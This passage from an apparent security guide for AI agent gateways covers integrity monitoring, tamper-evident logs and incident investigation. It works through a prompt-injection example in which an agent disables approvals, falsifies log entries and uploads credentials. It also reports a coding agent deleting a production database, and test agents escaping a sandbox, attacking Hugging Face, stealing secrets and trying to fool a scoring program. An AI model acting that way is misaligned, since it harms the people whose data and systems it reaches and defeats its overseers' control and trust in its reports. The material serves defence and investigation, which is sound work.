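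Ordinary software causes many of the alarms. Debian's maintainers supply AIDE with rules for particular programs and have had to relax them for files such as the system journal, whose access permissions change in normal operation. In June 2026, Debian was still adding rules for more programs. An agent gateway that rewrites its own settings file after an upgrade would need similar rules.

Reviewing every change should take little work for some agent files. Madatha studied 6,145 agent configuration files in public code repositories and found that developers revised the typical file 0.4 times a month, compared with 0.6 for files that control automated builds. At that rate, an operator with 20 such files would review about eight changes a month. But most of the files were only a few months old, and the study did not cover a personal assistant's settings or its `MEMORY.md`, which may change and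 trigger an alert every day.

Excluding files that change often from monitoring reduces noise but gives attackers places to hide files. In AIDE, an exclusion matches the beginning of a path unless the administrator marks where the path ends. Without that marker, a rule that ignores `workspace/memory` also ignores `workspace/memory-tools`, and an attacker can create that folder and put a script in it.

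Madatha's program also has a measure of similarity, which could spare an operator alarms about small edits. It treats the old and new versions of a file as sets of words, A and B, and computes

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all the words that appear in both. It rates a change as low risk if J is at least 0.8. This is a poor test for malicious edits, which can be very short. If an attacker adds five new words to a file with 100 different words, J is 100/105, or 0.95. Word order doesn't count at all. Suppose a file reads "Ask before deleting. Never ask before reading." An attacker can change it to "Never ask before deleting. Ask before reading." and J is exactly 1. Madatha acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds against changes in an agent's behaviour.

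A better way to reduce alarms is to look for the cause of each change. When the owner changes a setting through the gateway, the log should contain the request and the new hash, and the monitor can accept a change that matches an entry. The two changes in the example had no matching request, so both would still raise an alarm. The monitor has to read an off-host copy of the log, or an attacker could add the missing entry.

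### Automatic restoration

A monitor that restores files automatically shortens the time an altered file stays in place, but Kim and Spafford deliberately left this feature out of Tripwire. They warned that a rival program, which could automatically lock a changed file, might do so by accident or because of a badly written rule. A determined attacker might also trigger the lock to make files unavailable.

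The *soul-guardian* page on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of add-ons, warns that if the approved copies are wrong, the tool will overwrite good files with them. If an owner adds an urgent safety rule to `AGENTS.md` and forgets to approve the change, the tool will remove the rule. If an attacker can change the approved copy, the tool will install the attacker's version and restore it whenever the owner corrects the file.

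Restoring the file can also create false confidence. OpenClaw puts the instruction file into a session's prompt when the session starts, so any session that started while the altered version was in place keeps that version after the file is restored. The operator has to end those sessions as well. If the process that made the change is still running, it can make the change again. A process that rewrites the file one second after each restoration would keep its version in place for 29 of every 30 seconds.

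For policy files, a safer response is to stop the agent's tool calls, save the altered file and alert a person. An attacker can use this to stop the agent, as they can when a gateway refuses a policy with a bad signature, but that is the lesser harm. Restoring `SOUL.md` automatically is easier to justify, since the owner rarely edits it and soul-guardian keeps the altered copy.

### Harmful content in an approved file

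An unchanged hash shows that a file matches the version somebody approved. If that version was harmful, the monitor will protect it. Kim and Spafford recommended taking the baseline from a fresh installation, but found that administrators typically chose a machine they believed to be clean. At one site that suffered a break-in, this "safe baseline" turned out to be the first machine the intruders attacked.

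It is easy to make the same mistake with agent files because people copy them from one another. Madatha found that about 10% of the agent and build configuration files in the study were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories. If a popular template contains a harmful line, every exact copy has the same hash, so comparing projects would make the file look well established. A pattern search also found what looked like credentials in the configuration files of 3.2% of the repositories, although nobody had checked those matches by hand.

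An approved file can become harmful without changing. If `AGENTS.md` tells the agent to follow the instructions on a certain web page, whoever controls the page can change the agent's behaviour without changing the file's hash. The same applies to a hook that runs a script from an unmonitored folder. Before approving a baseline, an operator should read each file in an editor that displays invisible characters, then either add the target of each reference to the baseline or remove the reference.

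## Using the evidence to investigate and recover

At 10:02, the owner of the example machine responds to an alarm about the policy file. The upload happened more than a minute ago, and both the policy file and the log look normal. The owner has to prevent further damage, but acting hastily can destroy the evidence of what the agent did.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) groups incident response work under the headings detect, respond and recover. It replaced a guide from 2012, when responders usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide leaves out detailed instructions because they differ too much between technologies. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives a short checklist for one gateway: contain the incident,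 rotate (replace) credentials, audit what happened and collect material for a report.

### From alert to incident

Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident according to criteria set in advance. For a gateway, these could include a changed control file with no matching request from the owner, a log that doesn't match its anchor, and a log server that has stopped receiving the gateway's signals. A software upgrade or a network fault can cause any of these, so the owner should pause the agent and then look for an innocent explanation.

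People are too slow to contain much of what an agent does. In the example, the monitor raised the alarm at 10:00:31, when the second command rewrote the policy file. The agent read the credentials nine seconds later and uploaded them 12 seconds after that. Pausing the agent and everything it had started would have prevented the theft if a program had done it within nine seconds of the alarm. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software carry out some containment automatically, while still allowing people to act manually.

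*AIR* (2026) describes a system that automates the whole response to an agent incident. It detects the incident, tries to contain and repair the damage, and then writes a rule meant to prevent a repeat. The researchers judged by hand whether each response had worked. They gave no repair score for incidents that nobody could reverse, such as an upload of credentials, which the owner can revoke but can't retrieve.

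### Pausing the agent before stopping it

OpenClaw's checklist lists terminating the gateway first and collecting evidence last. Terminating first is right if the agent is still deleting files and the owner has no quicker way to interrupt it. But it erases anything the gateway held only in memory, such as the hashes of the original log entries. It also may not contain the incident, because background processes started by the agent can keep running after the gateway stops. If the gateway runs as a systemd service, stopping the service normally ends those processes too, but then their memory is also lost.

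Nelson and colleagues describe this conflict in general terms: a strategy that allows a fuller investigation may delay the return to normal work. Some organisations even divert an attacker to a sandbox and watch. The guide warns that the delay can be dangerous and advises consulting the legal department first. It is hard to justify with an agent that can steal credentials in 21 seconds. Pausing the agent avoids most of the conflict, because a paused process does nothing but keeps its memory. The owner can then collect the most perishable evidence first:

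1. Cut the machine's network connections from outside, at the router or the virtual machine's host.
2. Pause the virtual machine and save its memory and disk together. On a physical machine, freeze the gateway and all the processes it started as a group, so that none can react when another stops.
3. On a physical machine, copy the memory and list the running processes, network connections and open files. If a process still has a deleted script open, the owner can recover the script until that process ends.
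4. Copy the control files, logs, transcripts and databases with their timestamps. SQLite can keep recent changes in a companion file beside the database, so the owner needs both.
5. Copy the whole disk.
6. End the paused processes.

Someone without forensic tools can still disconnect the network, freeze the processes and copy the files. The copies need protection too, since a memory image is likely to contain passwords and keys.

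Following OpenClaw's checklist in order can damage evidence in other ways. The owner restricts the gateway's network address and messaging permissions before reviewing recent changes to the same settings, which overwrites some of the evidence unless the owner has already copied the settings. The default log is in `/tmp`, a folder that many Linux systems empty when they restart. The checklist also gives the location of transcripts as text files, whereas newer OpenClaw documentation places them in a database, so an owner should copy both the files and the database.

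Some of the evidence is on other people's machines and may expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing by default. The owner should therefore ask the model provider on the first day to preserve the session's records, and should suspend automatic deletion on the log server. The web page may also change or disappear, so the transcript's copy of the text the model received is better evidence than a later visit to the site.

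#### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. Nelson and colleagues note that responders don't always follow formal procedures, since most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution. Nelson and colleagues still count the collected data as evidence and recommend that investigators record their own actions.

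For a personal gateway, a page of notes may be enough. It should list each copy's hash, when it was made, who made it and where it is stored, as well as every command run on the damaged machine. If the owner gets an outside timestamp for these notes, a customer can later check that the copies haven't changed since then. The timestamp can't show that the owner didn't alter the originals before copying them.

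### Finding the last trusted point

Suppose the example gateway anchored its log after entries 4 and 8 and sent each entry to a log server as it was written. Suppose also that a monitor sent reports off-host showing which process changed the policy file or the log. The investigator works from copies on a clean machine.

The investigator starts with the anchor from 10:00:15. Recomputing the tree over the first four local entries gives n(1–4), which matches the anchored root, so nobody has altered those entries since then. The whole local log also matches the anchor from 10:01:10, but that anchor covers the rewritten entries, so the match shows only that nobody has changed the log since then.

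Next, the investigator compares the local log with the server's copy, entry by entry. The contents of the false entries here are invented.

| Entry | Local log | Off-host copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Same as the copy | Same as the local log |
| 5 | `ls reports`; policy `9c1e…` before and after | `sh cleanup.sh`; policy `9c1e…` before, `47b0…` after |
| 6 | Notes file read | Credentials read |
| 7 | Web page fetched | Upload to an outside address |
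| 8 | Session closed | Session closed |

The two versions diverge at entry 5. The server received its versions of entries 5 to 7 before 10:01:00, and the gateway's login there can add entries but not change them. The monitor's reports also support the server's version:

| Time | What the monitor recorded | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:31 | Process 4127 changes the policy from `9c1e…` to `47b0…` | The process number and both hashes in the server's entry 5 |
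| 10:01:00 | Process 4131, started by 4127, writes to the log | The differences in entries 5 to 7 |
| 10:01:05 | Process 4131 changes the policy back to `9c1e…` | No entry in either log |

Before combining records from several machines, the investigator has to compare their clocks. If the log server's clock were 20 seconds slow, the server would appear to have received entry 5 before the command ran.

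The last trusted point is the latest moment for which both the log and the control files can be shown to be unaltered. If t_log is that moment for the log and t_files is that moment for the control files, then

last trusted point = min(t_log, t_files).

The anchor sets t_log at 10:00:15. The monitor detected no change to the control files until 10:00:31, so the last trusted point is 10:00:15. If the monitor had scanned only every five minutes and last found the files intact at 09:58, the last trusted point would be 09:58.

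The server's copy of entry 5 doesn't extend the proven part of the log, because from 10:00:31 the attacker's code ran under the gateway's account and could have used the gateway's login to send the server false entries. The copies of entries 5 to 7 are probably accurate, since they match the monitor's records and incriminate the attacker, but an investigator should report them as probable rather than proven.

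The agent may also have been compromised before the last trusted point. It fetched the web page at 10:00:04, so if the page contained an injected instruction, that instruction was already in the model's context at 10:00:15. Restoring the session to that moment would then restore the cause of the incident.

#### Identifying the cause

Three explanations fit the eight events, and each predicts different evidence.

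| Cause | What the investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Injected instruction in the web page | The saved text contains the instruction, and the provider's log shows the model requesting the command after reading it |
| Bad skill | The instruction is in the skill's text or scripts |
| Intruder using the agent's account | The provider's log contains no request for the command |

The script's hash, `e07a…`, may narrow this down further. The owner had approved every run of `sh cleanup.sh` in advance. If the hash differs from that of the approved script, somebody replaced the script, and the investigator has to find out when.

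Finding an injected instruction doesn't prove that the model followed it. The investigator can replay the session in a sandbox with false credentials, several times with the planted text and several times without it. If the model issues the command only when the text is present, the text is probably the cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that such a reconstruction needs the same model version and settings as the original session, which a provider may no longer offer.

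An investigator may want to use a language model to search long transcripts. The transcripts still contain the planted instruction, so that model should have no shell, credentials or way to send messages.

#### Without the off-host copy

If the server's copy is missing, the last trusted point stays at 10:00:15, but the investigator can reach fewer conclusions.

| Conclusion | With the copy | Without it |
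|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 4 are unaltered | Yes | Yes |
| Approvals were off for 34 seconds | Yes | Yes, from the monitor |
| Somebody rewrote the log | Yes, in entries 5 to 7 | Yes, from the monitor, but not which entries |
| The second command was `sh cleanup.sh` | Probably | Only if another record has the request |
| The agent read particular credentials | Probably | Only if another record has the request |
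| The agent uploaded data to a particular address | Probably | Only if another record has the request or the connection |

The provider's log could supply the model's requests but not their results. The local transcript might contain the results, but the attacker could have altered it too. If the monitor's reports were also missing, the local log would pass every check and the owner might never learn that anything had happened.

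### How far the damage extends

Nelson and colleagues advise checking other possible targets, as well as the machines known to be affected, for signs of an incident. A superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere. In an incident involving an agent, the investigator should trace the credentials, text and control files to find other targets.

Services that accept the stolen credentials keep their own login records. The investigator should check these for logins after 10:00:52 and for newly created access tokens, because an attacker may have used a stolen credential to create a token that still works after the owner replaces the credential.

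Injected text can spread without any login. If the instruction came from a web page, the investigator has to find every session that read the page, every memory file or document that the agent wrote afterwards, and every other agent that read those files. An infected memory file brings the instruction back in the next session, even though the page is no longer in the context.

The altered policy affected every session on the gateway, not only the one that changed it. Any session active between 10:00:31 and 10:01:05 could have run commands without approval. The investigator should also search older logs for the upload address and the script's hash. OpenClaw's ledger returns nothing older than 30 days, so searching further back requires an off-host archive.

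### What records settled in the PocketOS deletion

Investigators need many of the same records even when nobody has attacked the system. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car-rental businesses. A production database holds the live data that customers depend on.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gave the company's account of the incident. The agent, a programming tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for tests, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds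 and seemed to destroy the volume's backups too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups. An owner whose data has been deleted should therefore ask the hosting provider to preserve everything it has, even if the interface shows nothing left to restore.

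Crane and Abdelwahab quote the same request to Railway's API, with the same volume identifier, so they agree on which action deleted the data. They also agree that the token permitted it, but not on whether PocketOS could have used a more limited one. Crane writes that every token had full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. An agent's log can't show who is right, though a dated copy of Railway's settings page might.

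Railway's record would probably not have shown that an agent was responsible, because the interface handled the request like any other with a valid token. That evidence had to come from the customer's coding session. If PocketOS had lost the session's transcript, Railway could have shown only that someone with the token had deleted the volume. Crane had already contacted lawyers when the account appeared, and in a legal dispute each side has a reason to doubt the other's log. Anchors made at the time would let each side check that the other had not altered its log since.

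The records are least useful for explaining why the agent deleted the volume. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. This answer is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it after the deletion, with the outcome and the accusation in its context. It could have produced a plausible explanation whatever the real cause was. Its outputs and tool results from before the deletion would be better evidence, since they could show, for example, whether it had looked up which environments used the volume. Ezell and colleagues caution, however, that even a reasoning trace from that time may not reflect how the model arrived at its action.

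After the incident, Railway began keeping volumes for 48 hours after they are deleted through its API, as it already did for deletions through its dashboard (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay helps whether a mistaken agent or an attacker deleted the volume, provided that the token used for the deletion can't also cancel the delay.

### Rebuilding from signed files

In the example, the owner should rebuild on a clean disk and copy as little as possible from the old one. Correcting the files known to be wrong isn't enough, because the second command may have changed others, and a checking program on the damaged machine may no longer report accurately. OpenClaw's checklist includes re-running its security audit and confirming that it finds nothing critical. The audit can catch unsafe settings, but a compromised gateway could falsify the result.

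| Action | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Rotate | The credentials in entry 6, then every other credential the account could read: gateway passwords, messaging and model-provider keys, SSH and cloud keys, browser sessions, the log server login and any log-sealing key |
| Restore | The gateway program, policy, approval list, instruction files, and the hooks and skills that pass inspection |
| Discard | The session and its context, unexplained scheduled jobs, `cleanup.sh`, the background process and any memory entry that nobody can vouch for |

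The owner should remove these items from the working system but keep them in the evidence copy, along with the false log entries. Entry 6 shows which credentials to rotate first. It can't show that the others are safe, because the background process could have read them without going through the gateway. OpenClaw's checklist covers the credentials of the gateway, its remote clients, messaging channels and model providers, but not SSH keys or browser sessions, which an agent with a shell may also be able to read.

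The owner should isolate and pause the damaged machine, then immediately start rotating credentials from another one, because malware may react when a credential stops working, as the npm worm of May 2026 did. Some new credentials take effect only after a restart. OpenClaw applies a new gateway password immediately if the login method stays the same, unless the password comes from an environment variable, a setting that the program receives when it starts.

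The rebuild then goes as follows:

1. Install the operating system and the gateway from their publishers' releases, after checking the signatures.
2. Take the control files from the off-host archive of signed versions. Remove approval-list item 14, which allowed `sh cleanup.sh` to run every time, and sign the result under a new version number.
3. Read each hook, plugin and skill and reinstall it from its source. Leave out any that nobody needs.
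4. Start with an empty memory. Bring back old entries only after a person has read them as plain text.
5. Add the new credentials, record a new baseline and start a new log.

Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. A backup from 10:00:45 would contain the policy with approvals switched off. One from the previous day would have the right policy but might contain the bad skill, if that was the cause. The date of a memory entry doesn't show whether it is safe either, because an attacker could have planted it months earlier.

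The new log needs new keys. Its first entry should give the anchored root n(1–4), which is the last trusted point in the old log, and a hash of the complete evidence copy, labelled as containing altered entries. A later reader can then check the genuine part and find the rest. Copying only the old log's final hash would link the new log to a history that includes three false entries. Nobody should correct the old log, even with the true entries from the server, because it would then match neither the second anchor nor the evidence copy.

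### Testing the restored gateway

Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root cause of a compromise and confirming that the restored system is clean before putting it back into use. On the example machine, the owner can ask the agent to change the policy file and check that the attempt fails, the monitor raises an alarm and the log server receives the entry. The owner should also stop the forwarding program and see whether anyone gets an alert.

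Testing whether the agent still obeys the planted instruction takes more work, because a model can respond differently each time. Suppose that it follows the instruction with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability that n test runs all pass is

P(all pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the problem occurs in 10% of runs, a single test passes nine times out of ten. The owner needs 29 runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to below 5%, and even then the result applies only to the instruction wording and model version tested. The owner can learn more by testing the controls, which means telling the test agent to attempt the harmful command and checking that the gateway blocks it, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it.

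### What an agent incident report should contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that merely collecting information about incidents does not enable people to learn from them, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for analysing agent incidents, modelled on investigations in aviation and other safety-critical fields. It sorts possible causes into three groups:

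- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent receives. Prompt injection belongs here.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a human.

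One incident can have causes in all three groups. In the PocketOS case, the broad token on disk was a contextual factor. If the agent did mistake a shared volume for a staging volume, that was an error of understanding, and deleting it without asking was an error of decision-making.

The proposal separates what a report should include from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask.

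| Kind of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, with times and identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system versions, links to public documentation, settings such as temperature | Technical documentation and a log of changes for each version |
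| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. For severe incidents, investigators might also get direct access to the model and its software to reconstruct what happened.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the attack but not how the model interpreted the instructions or why its filters missed them. Without the prompts, outputs and change logs, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

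Neither of the proposal's lists asks for evidence that the logs are genuine, which is its main gap for an agent with access to its own log. A report on the example incident could follow the proposal exactly and still include the false entries 5 to 7. The owner should add the last trusted point, the anchors and copies used to establish it, and the hashes of the control files in force. The report should also state which entries the investigator has proved unaltered and which are only probably unaltered.

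### Who must report, and by when

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers generally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. Under Article 73, they must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes, so a provider that wipes and rebuilds a machine too early may break the law as well as lose evidence.

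The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the high-risk rules, including the logging duties, to December 2027 and August 2028, the dates the Commission proposed in November 2025. Article 73 is in another chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

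Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The National Law Review notes that the postponement did not affect their reporting duties. For providers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which a provider can't supply without reliable logs.

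California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent ones to an authority such as the police. Few agent incidents would qualify. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

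New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports. IRMI lists the required contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model, all of which a developer could provide without submitting a log.

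The owner of the example gateway has none of these duties because they neither develop a frontier model nor provide a high-risk system. Data protection law may still apply if the stolen credentials gave access to customers' personal data. A business subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without the off-host copy, the owner might have to notify the authority before knowing which credentials the agent had uploaded.

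## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of agent evidence

The example incident has eight events on one machine, and the owner knows whose agent was involved. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to investigate thousands of actions by agents it couldn't identify. OpenAI was running those agents and had detailed records of their actions, but it didn't know that they had broken into another company.

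The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, their test environment had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a shared service called Artifactory. OpenAI did not intend them to leave this environment or attack outside systems, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through Artifactory. They then took control of a poorly protected server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up, and used it as a base. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories.

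### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but names neither the model nor its operator, because the company didn't yet know them. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical account. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups.

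Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' own logs on the Modal-hosted server. Its staff retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion. They translated the entries into shell commands and test submissions, then matched them with the platform's logs from its dataset workers and API. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, gives the number of actions for each day.

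| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and trying to keep access |

28% of the actions took place in the first two days, and OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face's logs could have recorded few of those early actions, apart from requests to its public site. Without the agents' logs, Hugging Face would still have known that somebody had run code on its workers, but probably not which commands the agents ran on the outside server, which other systems they tried, or that they were submitting answers to a test.

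The retrieved logs are weak evidence on their own, because the agents had administrator rights on the server that stored them and could have changed them. Matching them with the platform logs confirms only the actions that appear in both. Hugging Face also retrieved only some of the logs, so the agents may have taken more actions than the retrieved logs show.

The two companies' timelines disagree in places. noze puts the first administrator command on the outside server at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI lists the first code there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. One clock may have been wrong, or OpenAI may lack a record of the first session. Comparing the agents' logs with OpenAI's transcripts entry by entry might resolve the discrepancy.

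The security company HiddenLayer independently copied some of the agents' files. Its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories that the agents used to pass material to one another. HiddenLayer's monitoring system catalogued 547 objects there and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The agents, Hugging Face and OpenAI couldn't alter these copies, so investigators can use them to check both companies' accounts. The copies show only what the agents stored in those repositories.

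#### Harmless actions and unclear motives

A log that recorded only action names would have been misleading. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent made every destructive cloud request with an option that only simulates the result. A log without the arguments would omit that option, and the requests would look like attempts to wreck the company's systems. The log would also need to record results to show that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

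Even a full list of the agents' actions did not establish their motive. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's transcripts, which include the models' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The transcripts also show that about 700 agents took part, whereas Hugging Face's summary refers to a single agent.

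### Language models as investigators

The log's 17,600 actions were too many for anyone to read closely in the time available, so Hugging Face had language models go through all of them. The models rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the investigation, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. An operator who expects to use a model to investigate an agent should choose and test one beforehand.

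The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and the investigators found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. They could do this because the logs contained the encrypted data itself, not just hashes of it.

Language models also make mistakes as investigators. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse their transcripts. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and in another case it described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's source code under a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's account of the incident didn't make clear that the change was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule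 out that it had misled them deliberately. A model's report is therefore best used to find entries that a person then checks in the original log.

### Warnings that nobody connected

Both companies had warning signs before they understood what was happening. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but that the company hadn't given them enough priority and nobody put them together in time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a passage about having to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems". Hugging Face's first disclosure says such correlation revealed the intrusion. The accounts are compatible if the correlation succeeded only after the agents had spread.

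OpenAI's records went back much further.

| Date | What the agents did or a monitor reported | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to Artifactory | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent left a note there asking others for a missing file | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed similar activity around this time |
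| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access and created two accounts | None until 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitor reported scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity overloaded Artifactory, which then failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service |
| 13 July | Agents stole the key that signs Artifactory logins | None reported until the later investigation |
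| 19 July | A monitor reported unusual identity-related calls | Responders investigated and stopped the tests |

OpenAI found the earliest entries only when it looked back. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's early August talk, which said the agents discovered on 8 May that they could write files. The technical report, published on 26 August, lists a file from 20 April.

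The warning of 27 June is harder to dismiss as clear only in hindsight, because the responders had discovered that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The company's evidence didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests for good.

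File integrity monitoring might have helped here. The two administrator accounts and the plugins that the agents installed were lasting changes to Artifactory's configuration. OpenAI discovered them almost nine days after the agents created the accounts, because the service had failed. A daily comparison with an approved list of accounts and plugins should have revealed them within a day.

#### The match of 20 July

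On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that the attacker was OpenAI's own system.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 and concerned agents inside OpenAI's network. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents had also used an outside storage account, and responders preserved its files before removing them from public view.

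On 20 July, OpenAI found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among those files. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that the company had already replaced two during its own investigation. OpenAI treated this as a sign that the two incidents might be the same. That caution was appropriate because agents had also used credentials that were already public, which other attackers could have found. Hugging Face then reported that OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account appeared in its evidence, which made the link much stronger.

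The companies might have made this match earlier. Access tokens are usually long and random, so a victim can share hashes of them with little risk that anyone will recover the tokens. If Hugging Face had sent such hashes to large AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched its records for them before its own monitor raised an alarm.

### The first clean-up and its failure

On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 on 6 July, it brought a new copy online with the known weaknesses blocked. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route, less than 47 hours after the new copy had started.

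The accounts differ on what happened to the agents' messages. Willison's timeline lists their deletion as a step OpenAI took. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that switching to the new service wiped the cache and erased the messages. In its report, OpenAI says only that it preserved the old storage. The messages could have been erased from the live service but kept in the preserved copy. OpenAI can also date individual messages on the old service to the minute, so some record of them must have survived. But the outside investigators saw no board messages from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from before the wipe, so they couldn't check how the earlier activity led to the attack.

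#### Keys left in a shared cache

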